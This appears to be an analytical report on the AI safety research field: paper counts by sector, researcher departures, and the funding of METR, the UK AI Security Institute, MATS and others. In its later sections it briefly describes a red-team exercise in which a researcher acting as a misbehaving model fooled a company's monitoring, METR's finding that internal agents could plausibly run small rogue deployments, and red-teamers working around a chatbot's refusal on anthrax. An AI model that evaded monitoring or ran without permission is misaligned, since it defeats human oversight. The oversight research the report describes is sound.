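A like-for-like comparison would record the sector of every author's employer for the 2,328 safety papers and for other papers from the same conferences and years. It would apply the same counting rule to both groups and count nonprofits separately. Random samples of 400 papers from each group would be enough to estimate industry's share of each to within about five percentage points.

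The affiliations would have to come from the papers themselves. OpenAlex, the bibliographic database behind much of the baseline, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used it for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Leaving out Anthropic barely affects a count of all AI research but would seriously distort a count of alignment research.

### Five companies and six universities

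Strauss and colleagues come closest to a like-for-like comparison, though only for five companies and six universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies were Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington.

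| Papers | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, counted in full | 383 | 795 | 33% |
| Other generative AI, counted in full | 2,157 | 6,104 | 26% |
| Safety and reliability, counted by fractions of authors | 255 | 438 | 37% |
| Other generative AI, counted by fractions of authors | 1,272 | 3,140 | 29% |

The paper labels the second and fourth rows "all generative AI", but its totals add up only if those rows exclude safety papers.

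Under either counting rule, the companies' share of published safety papers from these eleven institutions is six to eight percentage points higher than their share of the other generative AI papers. This difference is more informative than the shares themselves, which are not estimates for the whole field because hundreds of universities are missing.

Strauss and colleagues define safety broadly, as anything that reduces harm or makes a model more reliable, before or after its release. They also write that companies carry out the vast majority of AI research today. Their own counts don't support this, since the six universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the five companies.

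The companies lead in citations. The next table covers all the generative AI papers, including those on safety, and splits credit for each paper and its citations in proportion to its authors' affiliations.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
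| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Counting only safety papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues estimate that, even after adjusting for subject, a company paper has about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%, so companies' choice of popular topics doesn't fully explain their lead.

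A few highly cited papers can account for much of a small company's total. The dataset lacks the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. The paper counts as alignment research and was also the basis of a product. Many of the people citing it may have been interested only in the product.

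### What companies study and what they leave alone

Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 safety papers in their sample, which came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, by topic. The table shows the main categories beside the closest ones in the conference survey. The categories match only roughly, and the company papers cover a shorter period.

| Topic | Conference papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
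|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback, scalable oversight | 621 | 27% | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 584 | 25% | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | 55 | 2% | 9 | 11% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 0 | 0% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | 1 | 1% |

Control means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. The other conference papers cover safeguards (199), monitoring (53), scheming and deception (34), the theory of agents (27), policy (26), strategy and forecasting (8), biological risks (3) and AI welfare (2). The other company papers cover power-seeking (3), honesty (3), unlearning dangerous knowledge (2) and designs that would be inherently safe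 (2).

Delaney and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Work on human feedback serves all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend people or break the law and, above all, more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that are ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges.

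Regulation gives companies a reason to develop safety tests. A company that writes its own tests can also influence what regulators ask for, and may be tempted to make the tests too easy. Interpretability research is harder to explain by such incentives, since few customers notice it, though it may help with recruitment. Anthropic wrote most of the company papers on interpretability, so those papers may reflect one company's history more than any general incentive.

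Model organisms could even harm a company's interests. A convincing demonstration that a model can deceive people might lead to stricter regulation, and a company that knew of such a flaw might be easier to sue for negligence. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and inherently safe designs to progress slowly without outside support. A reader asked why they hadn't included control, since it had no company papers and seemed to offer companies little benefit. Outsiders don't seem to have filled the gaps in control and model organisms either, at least at conferences, where the two areas together account for 14 of 2,328 papers.

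The count of 80 is too low. It includes a paper only if the company's website linked to it, or if its first author worked at the company and its title contained certain keywords. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability papers. The study also counted Anthropic's short research updates as papers because Anthropic did, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable.

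In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that counting papers is a poor way to compare sectors. He thought that safety research outside the companies was competitive with theirs in total, and had probably contributed more to safety after accounting for quality. This is the judgement of one expert who works outside the companies, and paper counts can't confirm or refute it.

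### What conference counts miss

Much safety research never reaches a conference and appears instead in preprints, workshop papers, company blogs and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Companies also publish system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. Even Strauss and colleagues, who collected research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, left out system cards, so a company's most thorough tests of its own models may not appear in any of these counts.

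The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a larger database of nearly 4,000 safety papers since 2020, including many preprints. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out those that were clearly about safety. This method can easily miss papers that few people cite or that cite little of the earlier work. Readers noticed that the database lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, and everything from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability work. The creator, who hadn't found a systematic way to collect forum posts, acknowledged that blog posts were underrepresented.

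Academics need conference papers for their careers, while researchers at companies and nonprofits can often publish a blog post instead. A count limited to conferences therefore probably overstates universities' share of safety research. It is less clear whether including informally published work would raise the share of companies or nonprofits more, since both use the same informal outlets.

### Do companies publish safety work more readily than capability work?

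If companies publish their safety research but keep most of their capability research secret, safety will look like a bigger part of their work than it is. Suppose a company does 100 projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the capability projects, outsiders will see five safety papers and nine capability papers. Safety will appear to be about 36% of the company's research when it is 10%.

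Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steeply at Anthropic. A commenter objected that little can be learned from such figures, because frontier companies rarely publish research that would improve the best models but often publish commercially useful safety work. Another reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. The decline at Anthropic may therefore be an artefact of that omission.

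There is good evidence that companies hold back capability research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publishing harder to protect its lead (cited in The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

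Strauss and colleagues also found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024. Their figures also show notable drops at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, which had no such rules, so DeepMind's drop may only reflect incomplete data for the latest year.

But companies hold back safety research too. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, Google DeepMind had also blocked work that showed its own models in a bad light or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Much red-teaming and safety testing produces findings of this kind. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished because it could help attackers. This may partly explain why it makes up a smaller share of company papers than of conference papers.

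People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety research goes unpublished. Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving that most of it does. A current researcher replied that the company publishes most of its work on existential risk, though it does little of it, and that the unpublished work is mostly about practical risks such as misuse. The researcher added that OpenAI rewards people more for improving products than for writing papers. Another person who has worked there reported resistance to publishing on existential risk in several projects.

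Companies probably publish alignment and interpretability research more readily than capability research, but the case is much weaker for robustness and for tests of their own products. Even a moderate difference in how readily they publish could explain the results from the eleven institutions. By fractional count, safety made up 17% of the companies' published generative AI research and 12% of the universities'. If the companies had withheld no safety papers and about 560 capability papers over those five years (a little under half as many as they published), safety's share of all their research, published or not, would have matched the universities'.

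Unpublished safety research makes the companies' share of safety papers look too small, but secrecy about capabilities doesn't affect that share. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had had twice as many safety papers at the three conferences, they would have appeared on at most about 18% of the total.

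## Has alignment research moved from independent institutes into companies?

Companies' share of alignment research has grown from almost nothing in the early 2000s to perhaps a quarter, but not because companies absorbed the institutes that started the field. Those institutes were small, and the two best known declined for reasons mostly unrelated to company recruitment. Since 2024, most of the established researchers whose moves made news were leaving companies. This is only weak evidence of a net outflow, because ordinary hiring doesn't make news.

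### Where the field began

Alignment research started in a small nonprofit and an unusual institute at the University of Oxford, whereas machine learning developed in universities and company laboratories.

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky came to see this as completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built up communities of people concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). In 2013 it made agent foundations its focus. This is mathematical research on how an idealised reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions.

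The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. FHI belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, so the OECD's rules would place it in academia, although people often group it with MIRI as an independent institute. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, former FHI member Anders Sandberg (2024) dates the institute's first technical AI safety hires to 2011 and 2012.

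McAleese's list includes ten technical people each at MIRI and FHI. If all 20 had joined frontier companies, they would make up less than a tenth of the roughly 220 safety researchers who probably work there. FHI produced more alumni than its size suggests, because it offered to extend only about 30% of its staff's first contracts. Even so, the two institutes could not have supplied most of the companies' researchers.

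### How companies acquired safety teams

DeepMind had contact with the institutes from the start. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011. Jan Leike is a clear case of a researcher who moved from one of the founding institutes into a company. He worked briefly at FHI before joining DeepMind in 2016, and later became a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

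OpenAI's safety researchers moved into industry without changing jobs. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, then set up a for-profit company in 2019 and moved most of its staff there. This was probably one of the largest transfers of alignment researchers from the nonprofit sector to industry, but it would not appear in a record of hires and resignations.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, as Kara (2026) notes in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*. A 2024 MIRI newsletter links the exodus from OpenAI to concerns about its commitment to solving alignment. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Anthropic later attracted engineers from its rivals. These moves can make Anthropic look like the centre of the field, but they left industry's share of it unchanged because the founders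 and engineers all came from other companies.

### Why the old institutes declined

FHI had plenty of money when it began to shrink. Open Philanthropy had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of this remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped hiring altogether. At its peak, FHI had around 40 staff across all its topics. After a freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, it gradually lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones. The faculty declined to renew the last contracts in late 2023, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

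Sandberg mainly blames the faculty's rules and slow decisions. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Sandberg is not a neutral witness, but also admits that FHI neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in dealing with other departments. Companies may have made it easier for FHI's researchers to leave, but they did not cause the freeze.

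Many of those researchers stayed outside companies. The largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit. FHI said in its closing statement that leading AI laboratories, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres had taken up its topics.

MIRI chose to do less research. In December 2020 its then director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By 2023 its leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public reaction to ChatGPT had made them more hopeful about government action. They put policy and communications ahead of research. The announcement of this change included a dissenting view that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should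 do more empirical work.

MIRI announced a new team for technical questions of AI governance in Stewart's *April 2024 Newsletter*, with two members and plans for five to eight. Two months later it parted ways with its agent foundations team, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected that work to produce significant results soon enough. The team's members became independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had looked for grants and jobs without securing any funding.

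One commenter on the MIRI newsletter had drafted an open letter against the split, but changed their mind after talking to the team, because as a separate institution it could raise money and set its agenda freely. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team replied to a forum post by the user Roko that some alignment research continued at MIRI, though "much less than before".

McAleese's list also records the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU) as closed in 2024, apparently by mistake. NYU (2026) announced in July that the group had joined a Microsoft programme for outside safety testers and received a gift of $25,000. The group's founder, Sam Bowman, had been on leave from NYU since 2022, leading a research group at Anthropic. According to Bowman's website, Bowman led the NYU group "during 2022-24", so probably only that leadership ended in 2024, although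 NYU still names Bowman as one of the group's three leaders.

Excluding NYU, the institutes that McAleese lists as lost had 20 technical staff in total, while nonprofits founded since 2023 had 126 by 2025. Independent alignment research therefore grew while its two founding institutes declined.

### Leaving the companies

Company researchers have been founding nonprofits since at least 2021, when Paul Christiano left OpenAI and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, also formerly of OpenAI, led ARC's work on testing models for dangerous abilities, which became the separate nonprofit METR in 2023. In 2024, after three years at ARC, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving moved to government directly from a company, leaving Google DeepMind to become research director of the UK institute.

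OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up in May 2024, less than a year after the company launched it to solve alignment within four years. The remaining members reportedly joined other research groups (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both left OpenAI but stayed in industry. Leike, who said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", went to Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

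Departures became more frequent in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and said that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The same month, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become the company's "chief futurist". Achiam left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years and planned to work on safe AI outside a major laboratory, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarizes a Wired report.

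Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving at about the same time, as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president (Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, among the July departures.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that governments will lack the will to restrain these companies while outsiders can't see what happens inside them. METR's assessments could show that independent checks are possible.

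Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he objected to the company's culture, in which the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

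### A ledger of moves

The table lists the moves described above and that of Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the nonprofit laboratory LawZero in Montreal in 2025. A dash marks a destination or reason missing from these accounts.

| Date | Who | From | To | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind | – |
| 2019 | OpenAI's safety researchers | Nonprofit | Company | OpenAI needed to raise capital |
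| 2021 | Anthropic's founders | OpenAI | Anthropic | Doubts about OpenAI's commitment to alignment, according to MIRI |
| 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | ARC | – |
| 2022 | Sam Bowman | NYU (on leave) | Anthropic | – |
| Early 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK government | – |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano | ARC | US government | – |
| April 2024 | Remaining FHI staff | Oxford | Various | The faculty did not renew their contracts |
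| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | Too little computing power; products came first |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | – |
| June 2024 | Agent foundations team | MIRI | Independent research | MIRI's leaders had lost hope of timely results |
| 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | University | LawZero | To build AI that is safe by design |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | – | Pressure to set aside what matters most |
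| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal | OpenAI | – | – |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | Outside the major laboratories | No single incident |
| August 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR | Companies need independent checks |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | – | Competition came before safety |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | – | A culture with too little room for care |

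Excluding the OpenAI staff of 2019, two named people moved into companies and nine left them. Only three of the nine (Christiano, Irving and Benton) definitely took posts in a nonprofit or government. The other six may have joined, or may yet join, another company. The net outflow is therefore between one and seven people, nearly all of it in 2026. It would be smaller under a strict definition of alignment research, since Robinson led safety reports and Heidecke ran a department.

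### Who is missing from the ledger

An outflow of seven people is small compared with ordinary hiring. Google DeepMind's safety team grew by about 90% in the 20 months to August 2024. If it ended that period with 40 people, it had gained about 19, twice as many as all the departures in the ledger. None of those arrivals made the news, nor did most of the people who left quietly.

The list overrepresents senior people as well. It includes many team heads and founders, because reporters notice when a team head resigns and people remember who founded an organisation. A junior researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a company for better pay has little reason to publish an essay about it. The list also leans heavily towards OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff attract the most coverage, and includes nobody from a Chinese company.

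MIRI's newsletter cites a Vox report that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. In 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce these agreements. Part of the apparent rise in departures over safety since then may reflect former employees being freer to say why they left.

The reasons people give for leaving can't fully explain who leaves, because many who stay agree with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs. Benton's former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% and was still at Anthropic. Benton writes that colleagues who want to do right feel trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Employers may also see departures differently. One source told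 Axios that OpenAI's executive departures that summer were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, though those who left included sales and operations chiefs, and the source didn't single out safety staff.

A better record would start with a fixed group, such as everyone who published alignment research in 2020, and list where each of them works now. It would include people who stayed where they were as well as those whose moves got little publicity.

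### Do companies drain the institutes or seed them?

Companies may take more from independent research than the people they hire. While on leave at Anthropic, Bowman continued to advise research at NYU but stopped accepting new students. When a company hires a professor, a university may also lose the researchers that professor would have trained, who don't appear in any count of departures. Companies can also discourage independent work without hiring anyone. MIRI's leaders lost hope partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of them had expected, which suggested that less time was left for slow theoretical research. OpenAI was also once an independent laboratory of the kind whose loss people now regret.

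There is also a good case that people who leave companies help to start and staff independent research organisations. On McAleese's list, METR alone has 1.5 times as many technical staff as MIRI and FHI had combined. People who have worked inside a frontier company know how it trains and tests its models, which is valuable in an organisation that checks such companies from outside. Benton's move shows that METR can still recruit from frontier companies five years after its founders left OpenAI.

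ARC and METR together have 35 of the 254 people (about 14%) McAleese lists under nonprofits, training programmes and independent research. Some other nonprofits also have founders who came from companies, so the total share of people at such nonprofits is higher, but most of the sector has other origins. LawZero, for example, came out of a university.

In an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer in October, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies, arguing that their work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so it can afford to hire some of them. Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that researchers inside companies have access to far more information and resources. The disagreement is largely about whether they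 can use that access to change what a company does. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that a company may not give even its own safety team the resources it needs.

The strongest evidence for draining comes from OpenAI's conversion and from individual academics such as Bowman, while METR is the best example of seeding. But both processes involve few people compared with the number entering the field. By McAleese's estimates, the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of the people in it in 2025 were not in it in 2022. Where these newcomers chose to work has probably affected each sector's share far more than the moves of established researchers.

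## What do nonprofits, training programmes and government institutes add?

Nonprofits and government institutes test models that companies haven't released, train newcomers to the field and pay academics to work on alignment. Much of this never becomes a paper, so publication counts understate it.

Nonprofits wrote 4.6% of the world's AI publications in 2024 but account for about 42% of the people on McAleese's list of safety researchers. The world figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes China, where Stanford HAI puts the nonprofit share at 2.2%. In the United States, nonprofits write about an eighth of AI publications. A share of papers isn't strictly comparable with a share of people, but nonprofit laboratories and training programmes still appear to make up an unusually large part of the alignment field.

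### Testing companies from the inside

METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff.

Much of METR's work consists of assessments. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

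As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. However, the software wasn't reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the attack almost immediately. Current models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find the same attack very difficult. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses.

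Outsiders can do this kind of research only if a company gives them access. METR's updates for 2026 include eight assessments that are each about a single company, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. METR may have preferred these companies, or others may have been less willing. Either way, testing that depends on consent will tend to cover the most cooperative companies best.

### A research institute inside government

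The UK AI Security Institute has more money than most nonprofits and direct access to ministers. Its *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, twice the 50 on McAleese's 2025 list. Not all of them should be counted as alignment researchers, since alignment and control are two of the seven research areas the page describes. The others include cyber attacks and AI's influence on people's views.

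The institute tests leading models before and after release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

Some of the institute's output is advice. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the institute had just sent him (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In it, the institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Such advice may matter more than a conference paper, but no bibliographic database records it.

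The institute also funds research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which it started in July 2025 with governments, companies and philanthropists. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, fewer than one in thirteen of all applications. With £27 million available, the average grant would be about £450,000.

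Two of the three projects the institute describes in detail are at universities. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and a Stanford team is trying to make training outcomes more predictable. This work would count as academic research if classified by the researchers' employers, although a government institute chose it and companies helped pay for it.

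The third project belongs to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit laboratory. Its planned system, Scientist AI, has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Delaney and colleagues thought this kind of work would need outside support, and governments are now providing it.

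### How a training programme produces a paper

MATS, the programme that led more AI safety papers at the big conferences than any other organisation, mostly recruits people who don't yet have a job in the field. Applicants for summer 2026 spent an hour or two on a general form. Those who got through the first stage faced some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they wanted to work with.

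The programme then lasts 12 weeks. According to MATS, most fellows run their own project and agree on its scope with a mentor in the first weeks. A research manager checks on progress and can help with a conference submission. Each fellow completes two milestones, which in the past have been a research plan and a poster at a symposium. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters continue. MATS chooses who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones.

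For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. At Amazon's 2024 price for a five-year reservation, the full computing budget would pay for about twelve A100s, whereas the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs. The budget has risen quickly from summer 2026, when fellows had $12,000 for the whole 12 weeks.

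Headcounts may miss a lot of this work. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, the largest cohort up to then. If three quarters of the fellows stay for six months, the cohort's research time is:

- 120 fellows × 12 weeks ≈ 28 years of full-time work
- 90 fellows × 6 months = 45 years of full-time work

The total is 73 years of work, with 62% of it in the extension, close to MATS's own estimate of about 60%. McAleese's list has 20 people at MATS. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Three cohorts of this size would do nearly 220 years of work annually, more than a third of McAleese's total for the whole field. That is an upper estimate, because some fellows work on policy, others may already be on the list under another organisation, and not every cohort will be this large.

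Companies supply some of the programme's mentors. MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 programme names eleven organisations that supplied mentors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two smaller companies, Goodfire and Apollo Research. It doesn't give the number of mentors from each, so companies could supply anywhere from a few of the 100 mentors to most of them.

When a MATS fellow's mentor works at Google DeepMind, a nonprofit pays for a project that a company researcher helped to choose. If the mentor is also an author, whether the paper counts towards industry or MATS can depend on the counting rule.

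### Who pays

The table lists some of the larger sums from 2025 and 2026, with one small gift from a company for comparison. The sums cover different periods, so they can't be added up.

| Source | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2026 |
| UK government | AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 |
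| Governments of Canada and Germany | LawZero | More than $200 million | 2026 |
| Foundations, individuals and other donors | METR | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $8.5 million | April 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $26.1 million in three grants | March to October 2026 |
| Governments, companies and philanthropists | Alignment Project | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | From July 2025 |
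| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million in model credits | Announced October 2026 |
| Microsoft | New York University's Alignment Research Group | $25,000 | 2026 |

Several of the largest sums come from governments. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million, almost twice the institute's yearly budget. This is a change for a field whose conference authors have thanked Open Philanthropy far more often than any other foundation.

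Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still makes very large grants to some organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, which is most of the funding it records from Coefficient Giving for that year. Epoch AI collects data on AI and doesn't do alignment research, but a safety nonprofit that relied as heavily on one foundation would also have to shrink or find other donors quickly if that foundation changed its priorities.

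Government money can also stop. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it promised to open applications for another round that summer. The institute now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants.

Companies give outsiders much less cash than these totals might suggest. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, but less than 0.02% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund. The £200 million in credits is for a separate laboratory that works on biological threats, and credits probably cost a company less than their face value.

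### Can they criticise the companies they depend on?

METR has the strictest funding rules of the organisations described here. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies. Its earlier policy on employees was looser. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Barnes also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

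Some of those incentives remain under the new rule. Companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its tests. Donors could replace that subsidy, but they can't provide access to models that companies haven't released. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may therefore risk losing access that is worth more to it than a grant. METR says it discloses any conflict it can't remove.

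The best evidence of METR's independence is what it publishes. It has reported that agents at four companies could plausibly go rogue on a small scale, and that one person could get past much of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited METR back since then, which suggests they weren't expecting only flattering reports. Readers still can't tell what a company chose not to show METR.

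A different worry about the Alignment Project is that companies could steer public research by helping to pay for it. The institute says that reviewers and a moderation board make the selection decisions, and it doesn't mention funders having a vote. Economic theory and the mathematics of training are hardly the product-ready work that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour, which is somewhat reassuring, but two or three examples out of 60 are weak evidence.

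Personal ties can create conflicts of interest even where no money changes hands. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British public agency that backs the Alignment Project, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a published letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Onwurah asked the AI minister what checks the government had made before agreeing, and whether some conflicts are too serious for Clifford to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. The second question applies more widely, because the AI Security Institute recruits many of its senior people from the companies it tests, and their experience helps make its tests good.

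### Nonprofits that become companies

Apollo Research operated as a nonprofit that tested models for scheming, meaning that a model pursues goals of its own while hiding them. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a MATS alumnus who has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

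Apollo argued that demand for its tests was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve, and that safety work needs to grow well beyond what philanthropy is likely to fund. The company raised money from venture investors and bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. Philanthropists still pay for part of its research and policy work.

Like OpenAI's conversion in 2019, the change moved researchers into industry without any of them changing jobs. It also gave Apollo a commercial side. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company had a product by May, Watcher, that blocks or records unwanted actions by coding agents. Apollo continued to research scheming, but put more emphasis on how it might arise in future models and less on testing current ones. Apollo said it would keep publishing its monitoring research so that the leading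 AI companies could use it.

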